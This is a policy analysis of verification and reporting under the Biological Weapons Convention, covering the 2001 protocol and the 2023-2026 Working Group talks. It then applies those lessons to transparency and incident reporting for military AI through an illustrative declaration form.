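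Georgia was still right to disclose the work. Russia already knew about the American presence, so silence would not have kept it secret, and visitors from 17 states left with more confidence in the center. Disclosure is riskier when it reveals something new and offers no way to check it. An entry that only named an "American military laboratory" would alarm some readers. If it also listed the unit's publications and funding and invited visits, those readers could test their suspicions.

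A smaller dispute shows how governments can use a request for information in both ways. At the August 2025 meeting, Belarus asked for more openness about Biocity, a biotechnology park in neighboring Lithuania with laboratories at BSL-3 or above. Belarus said it wanted to be sure that dual-use work was impossible there, and hoped Lithuania would provide the information in its CBM reports. No laboratory that handles dangerous microbes could give that assurance. If Biocity has no BSL-4 laboratory and does no biodefense work, Lithuania could meet the requirements of Form A by stating that it has BSL-3 laboratories somewhere in the country. It could also volunteer a description of the site. That might answer an honest question, but Belarus could also treat every detail as a reason to ask for another.

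## From reports to verification: the 2001 protocol and the negotiations of 2023 to 2026

The hosts of the voluntary visits decided what the visitors saw, just as a state that files a CBM report decides what goes into it. Between 1995 and 2001 the parties negotiated a legally binding agreement that would have limited both kinds of discretion. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and verification largely disappeared from the agenda for two decades. In 2022 the parties created a Working Group that has reopened the subject, and its mandate expires in December 2026.

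### Twenty-one possible measures

The 1991 Review Conference asked government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993. It identified 21 possible measures, according to Guthrie (2025). Off-site measures included declarations, satellite images and the monitoring of scientific publications. On site, inspectors might interview staff, check records, identify key equipment or take samples.

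None of these measures is enough alone. A sample can show that a laboratory has anthrax bacteria but not what they are for, and publications cover only the work that scientists chose to publish. Inspectors can learn more by combining the measures. If a site's declaration lists only diagnostic work, but its records show purchases of enough nutrients to grow thousands of liters of bacteria and its staff can't explain them, inspectors have good reason to be suspicious.

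In September 1993 the experts cautiously concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention. Guthrie notes that nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of the question since. When diplomats argue about what inspectors could detect, they still rely on a study that predates cheap genetic sequencing.

### What the draft protocol would have added

In 1994 the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would bind the states that joined it. In March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages that included his own compromises on the points still in dispute. The protocol would have set up an international organization with an executive council of member states and a technical secretariat.

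| Subject | CBMs | Draft protocol of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Political commitment | Treaty obligation, with a loss of some privileges for states that failed to declare |
| Handling of reports | The ISU circulates them | The secretariat would process and analyze them |
| Access to sites | None | Short visits to declared sites chosen at random |
| Doubts about a report | Private questions or Article V | A formal clarification procedure, which could include a visit |
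| Suspected violation | Complaint to the Security Council | An investigation, if the executive council approved it |

The duty to declare a site would have depended on "triggers", facts about the site that a government can establish without judging anyone's intentions. The triggers for annual declarations would have included participation in a biodefense program, maximum containment, some work at high containment (BSL-3), containment for plant diseases, certain work with listed microbes and toxins, and certain production facilities. States would also have declared their past offensive and defensive programs once, at the start.

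The list of microbes would have made the duty to declare more precise without narrowing the treaty's ban, since Article I would still have covered every microbe and toxin. Some university laboratories that Form A misses would probably have had to declare their work, but a project on an unlisted microbe at BSL-2 could still have gone undeclared.

### One laboratory's path from trigger to visit

The German army's institute in Munich is a useful example because its CBM entry and voluntary visit are both public. Under the draft, its biodefense work would have triggered a declaration, even though it has no BSL-4 space. Germany would have sent the secretariat an annual account of the site in a standard format, and staff there would have checked it for gaps and inconsistencies. They would probably have written to Germany about the ambiguous "5.179 €" in its report on 2011.

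The institute would then have joined the pool of declared sites from which the secretariat chose some at random. The draft capped visits of all kinds at 120 a year worldwide, so most sites could expect to go years without one. If the secretariat had chosen the Munich institute, Germany would have had about two weeks' notice. Up to four inspectors would have spent two days there, receiving a briefing, touring the site and talking to staff about whether the declaration was accurate. They could not have insisted on taking samples, and Germany would have controlled their access inside the building.

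This is less intrusive than it sounds. When Germany opened the same institute voluntarily in 2016, the visit also lasted two days and brought in many more people. The main differences are that under the protocol Germany would not have chosen the site or the date, and that the visitors would have worked for an international body.

If the inspectors had noticed a large BSL-3 area missing from the declaration, the secretariat or another party could have asked for a written explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the next steps would have been a meeting and then another visit to clear up that point. If Germany had refused to cooperate, the matter would have gone to the executive council. The same procedure covered sites that a state seemed to have left out altogether, so another government could have asked about an undeclared laboratory without accusing anyone of making weapons.

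A government that suspected weapons work could have requested a "facility investigation", often called a challenge inspection. It would have had to present its evidence to the executive council, and the investigation would have gone ahead only if a majority of the members present and voting approved it. Investigators could then have sought interviews, documents and samples, while the host could have taken steps to protect unrelated secrets. A permanent member of the Security Council could not have used its veto to block an investigation. It would have had to persuade enough other members of the executive council to oppose it, which is possible for a powerful state but considerably harder than casting a veto.

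### Why Washington said no

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no revision would make it acceptable. He argued mainly that a method that had worked for other weapons did not suit biology. He said the draft would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He also argued that declarations and visits could expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets, and that the protocol might weaken export controls on sensitive equipment.

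Supporters of the draft replied that they wanted to make cheating harder and had never promised to catch every violator. A government with a secret program would have had to either leave the site out of its declaration, breaking a legal duty and risking exposure by a defector or a satellite image, or declare it and keep up a cover story in front of inspectors. Critics of the American position also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for narrow triggers and limited access, so the United States was complaining partly about weaknesses it had helped to create.

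On trade secrets, supporters could point to the chemical weapons treaty, under which inspectors had been visiting commercial plants since 1997. Britain and several other countries had also held practice visits at biological sites and concluded that hosts could protect confidential information. American drug companies were unconvinced, and the Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994 had given them some grounds for doubt.

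A more specific reason for the worry about biodefense became public six weeks later. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep the germ-bomb and germ-factory projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the draft. The projects don't make the concern illegitimate, but they suggest that the protocol would have been inconvenient for Washington as well as ineffective against others.

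The American objections that the draft was too weak and too intrusive were consistent, although people sometimes say they contradicted each other. An honest company might have revealed a valuable process to inspectors who would never have found a hidden weapons laboratory. The better criticism is that Washington measured the draft against reliable detection, when the practical alternative was the CBMs, which had no analysis, visits or investigations. The draft would not have exposed a small, well-hidden program, but it would have given other governments more information than they have now.

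American opposition is the best-remembered obstacle to the protocol, but the parties might have failed to finish it even with American support. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the present Working Group, was in Geneva for the last stages of the earlier talks. According to Guthrie, he has reminded delegates that states still disagreed widely on many fundamental issues in the text.

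In December 2001, on the last day of that year's Review Conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference adjourned in disagreement and did not resume for a year. The parties have never formally revoked the mandate. When they created the present Working Group, they stated that it did not replace the older one, so the Ad Hoc Group still exists on paper.

### Whether biology can be verified at all

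Although bacteria reproduce, which is the usual argument against verification, they need a supply of nutrients to do so. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than Iraqi hospitals needed, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995, after months of questions about the medium, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents.

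This shows that accounting for growth medium can work when a program is large enough to fill bombs. But the inspectors had sweeping powers from the Security Council after Iraq's defeat, and they still needed four years. No government would accept such powers over itself in a general treaty. And a laboratory that was only designing a weapon would buy so little growth medium that its orders would look like a hospital's.

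A second difficulty is that the treaty defines its prohibitions by purpose, a rule specialists call the "general purpose criterion". Inspectors can't see a purpose, but they can check whether a site fits its stated one. A vaccine factory, for example, should have customers, quality records and a way to package its product. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the criterion as key to understanding how anyone might verify the treaty's prohibitions, and notes that diplomats rarely mention it.

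Whether compliance can be verified depends heavily on the scale of the program and on what "verify" means. Near-certainty that no state has a biological weapon is impossible. But the Iraqi and Georgian cases suggest that verification can offer a reasonable chance of finding evidence of a large program, or of clearing an innocent site of a specific accusation. Many governments that say biology cannot be verified seem to have near-certainty in mind, while their critics seem to mean the more modest standard.

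Guthrie says the remaining question is one of policy: "how much verification is enough?" He points out that doubling the budget for training might roughly double the benefit, but doubling the budget for verification does not double confidence. He also argues that routine visits are useful even if they catch no one, because governments keep their declarations accurate and up to date when they expect someone to check. This may be the most dependable benefit of visits, since so many gaps in CBM reports come from poor coordination between ministries.

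### The Working Group and its draft report

The 2022 Review Conference set up the Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty in seven areas, including the CBMs and verification. The conference gave the group 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. All decisions need consensus. The group missed that target, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, and added a session in February 2026.

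Delegates work from a draft report that is color-coded by level of agreement. Green marks text accepted in a formal meeting, and yellow marks text accepted only informally. Even green text is provisional, because any state can withdraw its agreement if the whole report fails. The chair told delegates in August that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026), and said he had no doubt that some would reopen green text in December.

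The most useful guide to the substance is the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair submitted that October. Delegates have revised it many times since, so it does not show the wording they had accepted by August 2026. Its main provisions on the CBMs were as follows.

| Provision | What would change |
|---|---|
| A training program, regular courses and an informal network of experts | Help with filing would come partly from the treaty's regular budget, not only from donations |
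| "Step-by-step" reports | States in difficulty could file some forms first, with complete reports as the aim |
| Factual compilation by the ISU | The secretariat would publish information on submissions that might reveal trends and needs |
| A review process from the 2027 Review Conference | States would discuss changes to the forms, and would then review them once every five years |
| A platform for voluntary transparency measures | The ISU would collect lessons from visits and similar exercises, using donated money |

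The ISU already offers most of this help, so the training provisions would mainly make it more secure. The idea of a network of experts dates back to 2012.

The factual compilation could matter more, depending on how states read it. A broad reading would let the ISU publish totals that no official body compiles today, such as the number of states that declare a biodefense program. But the draft limits the task to what is "in line with its existing CBM reporting mandate", and a cautious ISU might take this to mean that it should just keep counting which states file reports. Under either reading, the ISU could not question a report's accuracy.

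A regular review would put the forms on a fixed schedule for revision for the first time. It could take up the undefined word "substantial" in Form A, questions about accidents, or agriculture. Russia has proposed extending Form G to factories that make animal vaccines. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including those to agriculture. Any change to the forms would still need consensus, and a review can easily end with no changes.

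The CBM section of the October 2025 draft left out two of the more ambitious ideas, which were to make the reports mandatory and to make more of them public.

### An agreement to negotiate about verification

The draft proposed an open-ended working group, which any party could join, to develop verification measures such as inspections and declarations. The draft itself would not put any such measures into effect. States suggested that the group meet for 20 days a year. It would consider visits and off-site methods, mandatory declarations, ways of investigating suspected violations, and whether the treaty needs its own organization. It would also draw on practice runs that states held with industry.

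Nearly all these subjects are familiar from the Ad Hoc Group. In 2026 the parties were negotiating the agenda for a group that might write a new treaty text. This put them far behind where they were in 2001, when they had a complete text in front of them, but it was movement after two decades without any.

Under one provision, the new group would study how to fit mandatory declarations together with the existing CBM reports, on the understanding that the CBMs can complement verification but should not replace it. In August 2025 delegates had agreed that some of the information would overlap but that the CBM forms could not simply become the declarations. A small ministry might then have to complete two similar questionnaires, one of them legally binding. The obvious remedy is to let states enter shared facts, such as a laboratory's address and size, once for both.

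### Who wanted what

The United States has tried to keep verification narrow. In February 2026 it proposed focusing on Article I, the basic ban, and Article II, which requires states to destroy any biological weapons they have or divert them to peaceful use. This would leave out Article III, which forbids helping anyone else to acquire such weapons, and several delegations objected. Others wanted to go much further and verify Article X, under which states promise to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Verification would then cover whether rich countries were sharing enough technology, as well as whether states had weapons.

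States also disagreed over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some insisted that a verification system can work only if all of it is legally binding. Others favored a binding core with voluntary additions. The United States raised questions about the phrase again in August, even though every party had accepted it in 2022. India wanted the text to state that any system would apply equally and without discrimination to all parties.

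Russia and Iran have raised the most persistent objections to the draft as a whole, according to CBW Events, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. On the CBMs, Russia wanted a commitment to consider proposals that states had already made, including its own for a form on overseas military laboratories. It has also defended the consensus rule and used procedure to slow progress. Its objections reduced the parties' annual meeting in December 2025 to a single day without substantive debate, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). In February 2026 the Russian delegation suggested that the talks, then in their fourth year, were only at a "first reading", which the chair firmly rejected.

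Iran's priority in August was peaceful cooperation. It wanted stronger wording on Article X and a reference to export control regimes, which many developing countries regard as a barrier to technology they are entitled to. India's delegate, who was trying to broker a compromise on the subject, told the meeting that states would not give way on one contentious issue until they knew what they would get on others. Because the report is a package, a dispute over the sale of fermenters can delay agreement on a laboratory declaration form.

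Switzerland has mostly acted as a mediator. Its diplomat Laurent Masmejean and Angel Horna of Peru led the informal work on the CBMs and focused on making filing easier and giving states more reason to file. In February they could not settle whether the text should list earlier proposals for changing the CBMs. Switzerland also supports voluntary visits, so it had a stake in the outcome.

The United States, along with Russia and Iran, contributed to the slow progress. In August it was the only delegation to speak against letting donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union, contribute to a proposed assistance fund, and the only one to oppose a compromise on geographical representation among scientific advisers. Still, CBW Events reported in February that the vast majority of delegates supported the overall package and that only a few delegations were holding it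 up.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump surprised specialists by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* observed that the speech seemed to suggest Washington might accept verification after more than two decades of opposition, though, judging by its title, it found little substance in the speech.

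Others were more welcoming. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the attention from a head of state timely and the use of advanced technology promising. The speech contained little detail, so Fluegel (2025) was sensible to urge the parties, in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, to spend less time analyzing the details and more time using an unexpected political opening.

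The United States followed up with a side event in Geneva in December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, attended, which showed that the proposal had political backing, but CBW Events noted that many aspects were unresolved. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another event, on AI tools for implementing the convention. Its aim, according to the description published by UNODA, was much more modest than a verification system that everyone can trust. Participants would discuss practical applications in the near term, and longer-term opportunities once models had matured and more of the necessary data was available.

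AI could help with the tasks that nobody does now, such as translating the CBM reports, flagging that a laboratory's floor area had grown tenfold, and comparing a declared research program with its scientists' publications. VEREX listed off-site measures of this kind in 1993, and software can now carry them out far more cheaply than officials could.

The main limits are access and trust, and better models would not remove them. Software can't show what happens inside a sealed room, and a program that publishes and declares nothing leaves little to analyze. If the system flagged something odd, a person would still have to ask the government concerned and perhaps visit the site, and the convention has no routine procedure for either. Governments would also want to know who built the system and chose its data. Neither Russia nor the United States would accept conclusions about its own laboratories,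 such as those in Sergiyev Posad and at Fort Detrick, from a model built by the other.

An international secretariat that used AI to prepare questions, and had the right to ask them and follow up on site, would be a real advance. But to create one, states would have to make legal and political decisions they have avoided since 2001. The American position in the Working Group is therefore better evidence of US intentions than the speech, and in 2026 the United States was still cautious there about binding measures.

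### The position before the final session

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, marked in green or yellow, up from about 60 percent at the start of February. This percentage somewhat overstates their progress because it is based on word count, and the hardest disputes can be over very few words. The chair compared the work to climbing the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem.

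The whole section on the CBMs was green. The last paragraph to be settled balanced proposals for changing the CBMs against proposals for voluntary transparency measures. When delegates first saw Peru's compromise, Iran and the United States both asked for more time, and the chair said these meetings were funny because "we can have agreement between USA and Iran". Delegates accepted an updated version that afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript.

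On verification, nearly all the points describing what the future working group might discuss were green. The Dutch facilitator had found a compromise by borrowing language about prohibitions from Article I. Other disputes remained, including those over the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the parties' annual meeting and the rules for the assistance fund.

The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). When the session opened, the group had still not adopted its report. The parties' annual meeting, planned for 14 to 16 December, was to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference, which would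 have to approve any recommendations.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some delegates had begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious candidate. Since that treaty bans the use of biological weapons but not their development, it might help with investigating attacks but would give states little basis for asking about laboratories.

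Even if the negotiations succeed in December, verification would still be a long way off. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group would report to the Review Conference after next, which the parties expect to hold in 2032. Until at least then, they would still rely on the CBMs, voluntary visits and their own intelligence.

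## Military AI: what states report about safety now, and how a declaration form might work

BWC parties have exchanged reports for almost forty years and are still negotiating whether the reports should be checked. Governments have no such exchange for military AI. They have signed political commitments, sent their views to the United Nations and published some of their own rules, but nothing requires them to tell one another regularly how they test these systems or what has gone wrong with them.

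The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains the clearest promise of disclosure. The United States launched it in 2023 at a summit in The Hague, the first of three on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third, in A Coruña, Spain, produced recommendations titled *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026). In 2025 governments also sent their views to the UN Secretary-General, who summarized them in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, 2025).

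| Document | States taking part | What they disclose | Regular reports to other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | "Appropriate information" on how they carry out ten measures | No format, deadline or recipient |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, 2026 | 45 | Policies, oversight arrangements and methods of review, "where consistent with national security" | No |
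| Secretary-General's request, 2025 | 31, plus the European Union | Views on opportunities and risks | No, a single request |
| US Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023 | United States | The procedure for approving autonomous weapons | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 27 EU members | Nothing about purely military systems | No |

### Promises without a schedule

States that endorse the Political Declaration say they will test their military AI throughout its life and train the people who use it. They also promise safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. These subjects would make good headings for an annual report. But the declaration calls for states to release "appropriate information", and a government could plausibly claim to have done so after publishing one strategy paper. The declaration also says "relevant defense personnel" should be able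 to audit how a system was developed, which helps a military examine itself but gives foreign governments no information.

The endorsing states might have gone on to agree on something more specific. At their first plenary meeting, in March 2024, they planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to the legal and policy website Just Security.

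The REAIM summits have lost support too. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that only about a third of the countries in A Coruña agreed to the document (35 of 85, according to Dawn's article of the same title). Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. By late February, 40 countries had agreed, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, noted that this was the first of the three documents to have neither American nor Chinese support.

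The list later grew to 45 states in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Russia, India and Israel are also missing, but the signatories include Britain, France, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, so the list is not limited to states with little military AI to report.

The text they endorsed contains most of the parts of a reporting system. It encourages each state to name a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", and to keep audit trails with a way to report incidents. It also suggests sharing risk-assessment methods, exploring visits to facilities and considering arrangements for crisis communication. But the incident reporting is part of each military's own record-keeping, and states have not agreed on a form, a date or an office to receive what they share.

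### What states told the United Nations

SIPRI notes that the Secretary-General's report was the first on military AI. The UN sent its request in February 2025 and published the replies it received by 11 April. China, Russia, India, Iran and Israel replied, so the report includes several military powers that the 2026 summit document does not. The United States was not among the 31 states.

The request covered opportunities and challenges, and states replied with statements of policy. Argentina, for example, listed logistics, intelligence processing, cyberdefense and training as priority uses, and warned of undetected bias and shorter times for human decisions. A foreign analyst would learn what worries Argentine officials, but not which systems their armed forces use or how they test them. The replies included a suggestion that the General Assembly could request regular reports on the technology's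 development. Because the Secretary-General would write these, they would be closer to a survey of the field than to an exchange of national declarations.

Governments held their first UN meeting devoted to military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, although most wanted to keep talking. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

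Separate talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action, ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia left open whether the measures would be binding. Even a strong agreement on these weapons could leave out much of military AI, including software that recommends targets to officers or advises them on tactics.

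### National and European rules

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The directive is public, so foreign governments can see what the reviewers are supposed to consider, but it does not require the department to tell them which weapons passed, which failed or how long a review took.

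The directive also deals with weapon systems, so it may not cover all the software that helps people choose targets. Klare cites the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. Many foreign governments would ask about software like this first.

The EU AI Act's reporting duties for civilian AI include telling regulators about serious incidents involving high-risk systems. But the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells image-recognition software to hospitals and armies could therefore have to report a failure in a hospital, while the act would not cover a version made only for an army.

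American officials made a broader claim about safety in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), telling a UN committee that "secure, robust, and resilient" AI would reduce unintentional harm in war. This may be true, but other governments would need evidence from tests or operations to judge it.

### Proposals for sharing more

Specialists have suggested confidence-building measures for military AI for several years. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defense scholars, proposed that states be more open about how they test these systems. They also proposed rules for encounters between autonomous ships and aircraft, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. They worried that a malfunction or unexpected behavior by a machine might look like a deliberate attack.

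Sarah Shoker and colleagues' report on a 2023 workshop focused on the large general-purpose models that companies build. Its ideas included sharing information about incidents, testing models jointly for dangerous behavior, and publishing "system cards" that describe what a model can do and where it fails. Much of this information would have to come from companies, whereas governments submit BWC reports.

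Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, explains why governments find openness difficult. Companies lead much of the research, the same software can serve civilians and soldiers, and even the developers may not know how a model reached its answer. Militaries respond by keeping more secret, which makes it harder for rivals to judge one another's strength. Romansky distinguishes measures on capabilities, such as data exchanges, from measures on behavior, such as crisis hotlines. She draws lessons from the EU AI Act, including its focus on specific risks, and recommends investing in an oversight body that works with information, which the BWC exchange has never had.

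*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas 2024), a study for UNIDIR, makes the most direct use of the BWC experience. It lists the CBM forms among the precedents for sharing information, but calls filing "rather scant and inconsistent". Puscas reports that specialists consider unwillingness to file a bigger problem than lack of capacity, although Bhutan and others told BWC parties in 2025 that lack of capacity was the bigger problem. Puscas also mentions the criticism that science could overtake the forms. BWC parties have not revised the forms since 2011, and AI forms left unchanged for that long would be more likely to fall behind.

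In May 2024 UNIDIR presented a list of possible measures to officials from selected states, who scored each one from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for likely impact.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish lessons on testing and evaluation, voluntarily | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
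| Agree on principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish general information on legal reviews of weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international body for exchanges on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas warns that these scores do not represent all UN members, and most of the differences are small. Still, the officials clearly favored measures that each state could carry out alone over new international bodies. The list did not include an annual declaration form, so the survey does not show how much support one would have. The closest measure on the list, publishing lessons on testing, scored well, perhaps because each government could choose which lessons to publish.

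In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Nicolò Miotto argues for measures based on a different precedent, an agreement among members of the OSCE, the European security organization. Under the Vienna Document and its earlier versions, states exchange military information every year and accept inspections on their territory. On inspections, it is a stronger model than the BWC exchange, where nobody may visit a declared laboratory without an invitation. But software would be harder to inspect than tanks, which an inspector can count.

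Work in 2026 has moved closer to the idea of a declaration form. An advisory board to the Secretary-General has begun a two-year study of confidence-building measures. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) describes the study and mentions voluntary transparency declarations, incident notification and common testing standards. Two ISU officials, Daniel Feakes and Alex Lampalzer, briefed the board on lessons from the BWC, such as the value of help tailored to each state. The board has not decided whether measures for military AI should address safety, security or both. Its final recommendations are due in June 2027.

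Irma Arguello, who spoke at the June meeting in Geneva, is concerned with states that buy military AI from others. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, she calls for systems that buyers can audit and for communication about incidents, and lists five questions for governments to consider before they sign a contract. Buyers need such information to report on the systems they buy. A defense ministry that has never seen a supplier's test results could only repeat in its declaration what the company told it.

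### An illustration: Form A adapted to military AI

The following form is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It adapts the main fields of Form A and adds one on incidents.

| Field | Question | Is there an agreed standard? | Could outsiders check the answer? | What might it reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Which military uses of AI does the state test and oversee? | No | Partly, from strategies and contracts | Capabilities, if it names systems |
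| Budget | How much does it spend on testing and oversight? | No | Partly, where budgets are public | Neglect of safety, if the figure is low |
| Contractors | Which companies do the work, and what do they do? | No | Often, from contracts and company news | Dependence on a supplier |
| Test sites | Where are the main ranges and computing facilities? | No | Ranges usually, software testing rarely | The kinds of weapon under development |
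| Highest risk class | How many systems are in the top class? | No equivalent of BSL-4 | Rarely | Capabilities |
| Publication policy | Which rules, methods and results are public? | None needed | Yes | Very little |
| Incidents | What went wrong, and which systems did the state suspend? | No common military definition | Usually only after visible harm | Weaknesses |

The publication policy is the only field that does well on every test, but it is also the least informative. A good form could improve several of the others.

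The first difficulty in declaring a military AI program is deciding what counts as AI. The Political Declaration's definition includes making predictions and generating recommendations, so it would cover software that forecasts demand for spare parts. Officials at the UNIDIR workshop raised the lack of a definition, and others replied that states had agreed on measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. A form could likewise avoid defining AI by listing uses, such as recognizing targets, steering drones or advising commanders, and having states report on each one.

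**Budget and contractors.** States seldom buy safety testing separately. If a company develops a drone for €100 million and tests it throughout, officials could report almost any part of that sum as spending on safety. The figures would be useful mainly for comparing one state's reports over time, provided it calculated them the same way each time.

Form A's "substantial proportion" threshold would also work badly for military AI, because a large cloud company could run most of an army's AI while earning a tiny part of its income from the contract. States should instead list every company that does more than, say, a tenth of the program's work.

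Analysts have a fair chance of finding a range where drones practice attacks, because it needs land, airspace and often warnings to pilots. But engineers can test target-recognition software on stored images in an ordinary data center. Unlike a BSL-4 laboratory, such a building reveals little to outsiders about its use, because the same computers might test a weapon and process payrolls on the same day.

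**Highest risk class.** Military AI has no category as clear as BSL-4. The Political Declaration calls for senior oversight of "high-consequence applications" but does not define them beyond including weapons. A form could sort systems by what they do:

- Class 1: administration, maintenance and supply
- Class 2: analysis of intelligence and advice on plans
- Class 3: recommending targets for a person to approve
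- Class 4: choosing and attacking targets without further approval

Officials could apply these classes without estimating the probability of an accident. But the classes are based on what a system does, which doesn't always match how risky it is. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Such a gun would be in class 4, although navies understand it well and use it in narrow circumstances. A new class 3 system that suggests hundreds of targets a day might endanger far more civilians.

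The line between the top two classes also depends on how people use the system. If an officer has ten seconds to approve each recommendation and almost never refuses one, a class 3 system works much like a class 4 system, and a label on the software would not show this. A report could give the average approval time and the share of recommendations that officers reject, but both figures could help an enemy. States could more easily answer a separate yes-or-no question about whether AI can start a nuclear launch without a human decision, because the answer reveals no technical details, though other states could not easily check it.

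A field on publication policy would give analysts a list of rules and test methods to compare. It could also show that a state publishes its principles but never its results. Analysts would have reason to ask about a sudden change, such as a military that stopped publishing evaluations after releasing them for years.

### Counting incidents

The incident field would add the most to what governments now know, and it is the hardest to design. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths and serious damage to property. A military form could not use that definition unchanged, because weapons can cause both when they work as intended. The form would need to cover unintended behavior, such as a drone that leaves its assigned area, a system that identifies an ambulance as a tank, or software that keeps running after an order to stop.

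States would also need a rule for counting failures. A failed laboratory seal affects one room, but a faulty software update may give every drone that receives it the same fault on the same day. One government might report this as a single defect, and another as 200 affected drones.

An incident total can mislead even when "incident" is clearly defined. Suppose a state reports 9 incidents in one year and 31 in the next. If its systems operated for 3,000 hours in the first year and 20,000 in the second, the rate fell from 3 incidents per 1,000 hours to about 1.6, even though the total more than tripled. Readers need the hours to interpret the total, but publishing them also reveals how heavily the military relies on AI. A state could publish only the rate, but then readers couldn't tell whether it was based on thousands of hours or a few dozen.

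Suspensions may be a better starting point, because each is a clear, dated event, like the CDC's action against the Dugway laboratory. On an AI form, states could report how many systems an authority outside the responsible unit had suspended or withdrawn, and how many returned to use after a fix. These counts would depend less on whether a commander was willing to call something an accident, but a military with no such authority could truthfully report zero.

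States should report the details of a problem only after they have fixed it, because a description of how a system mistakes one object for another is close to a set of instructions for fooling it. Waiting for a fix gives less protection here than it would for a laboratory. Replacing a laboratory's faulty lock secures that door, but several militaries may use software built on the same commercial model, and some may not have installed the fix. The supplier would need to confirm that every user had received it before anyone published the details.

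### What governments could gain

To complete a form like this, a defense ministry would have to compile an inventory, which many ministries may find harder than they expect. Different services buy software separately, and a supplier can add AI features to a product through a routine update. An official listing every class 3 system would have to ask each service what it used. BWC parties report that surveys of their laboratories revealed gaps in their own knowledge, and surveys of military software could easily reveal similar gaps.

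A declaration would also give each government someone to call. REAIM's signatories have agreed to encourage national focal points. UN members have gone further in cybersecurity, with a global directory of contacts and exercises to practice using it, which Puscas describes. An annual report would help keep such a directory current, because somebody would have to sign the report each year. If an unmanned boat from one country entered another's waters, the two governments would at least know which offices should talk to each other.

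Other states could also use the report as a basis for questions. If a state listed two class 4 systems one year and nine the next, a neighbor could ask about the seven additions without revealing what its spies had learned. The state might answer evasively, but an evasive answer about its own figures would also be informative.

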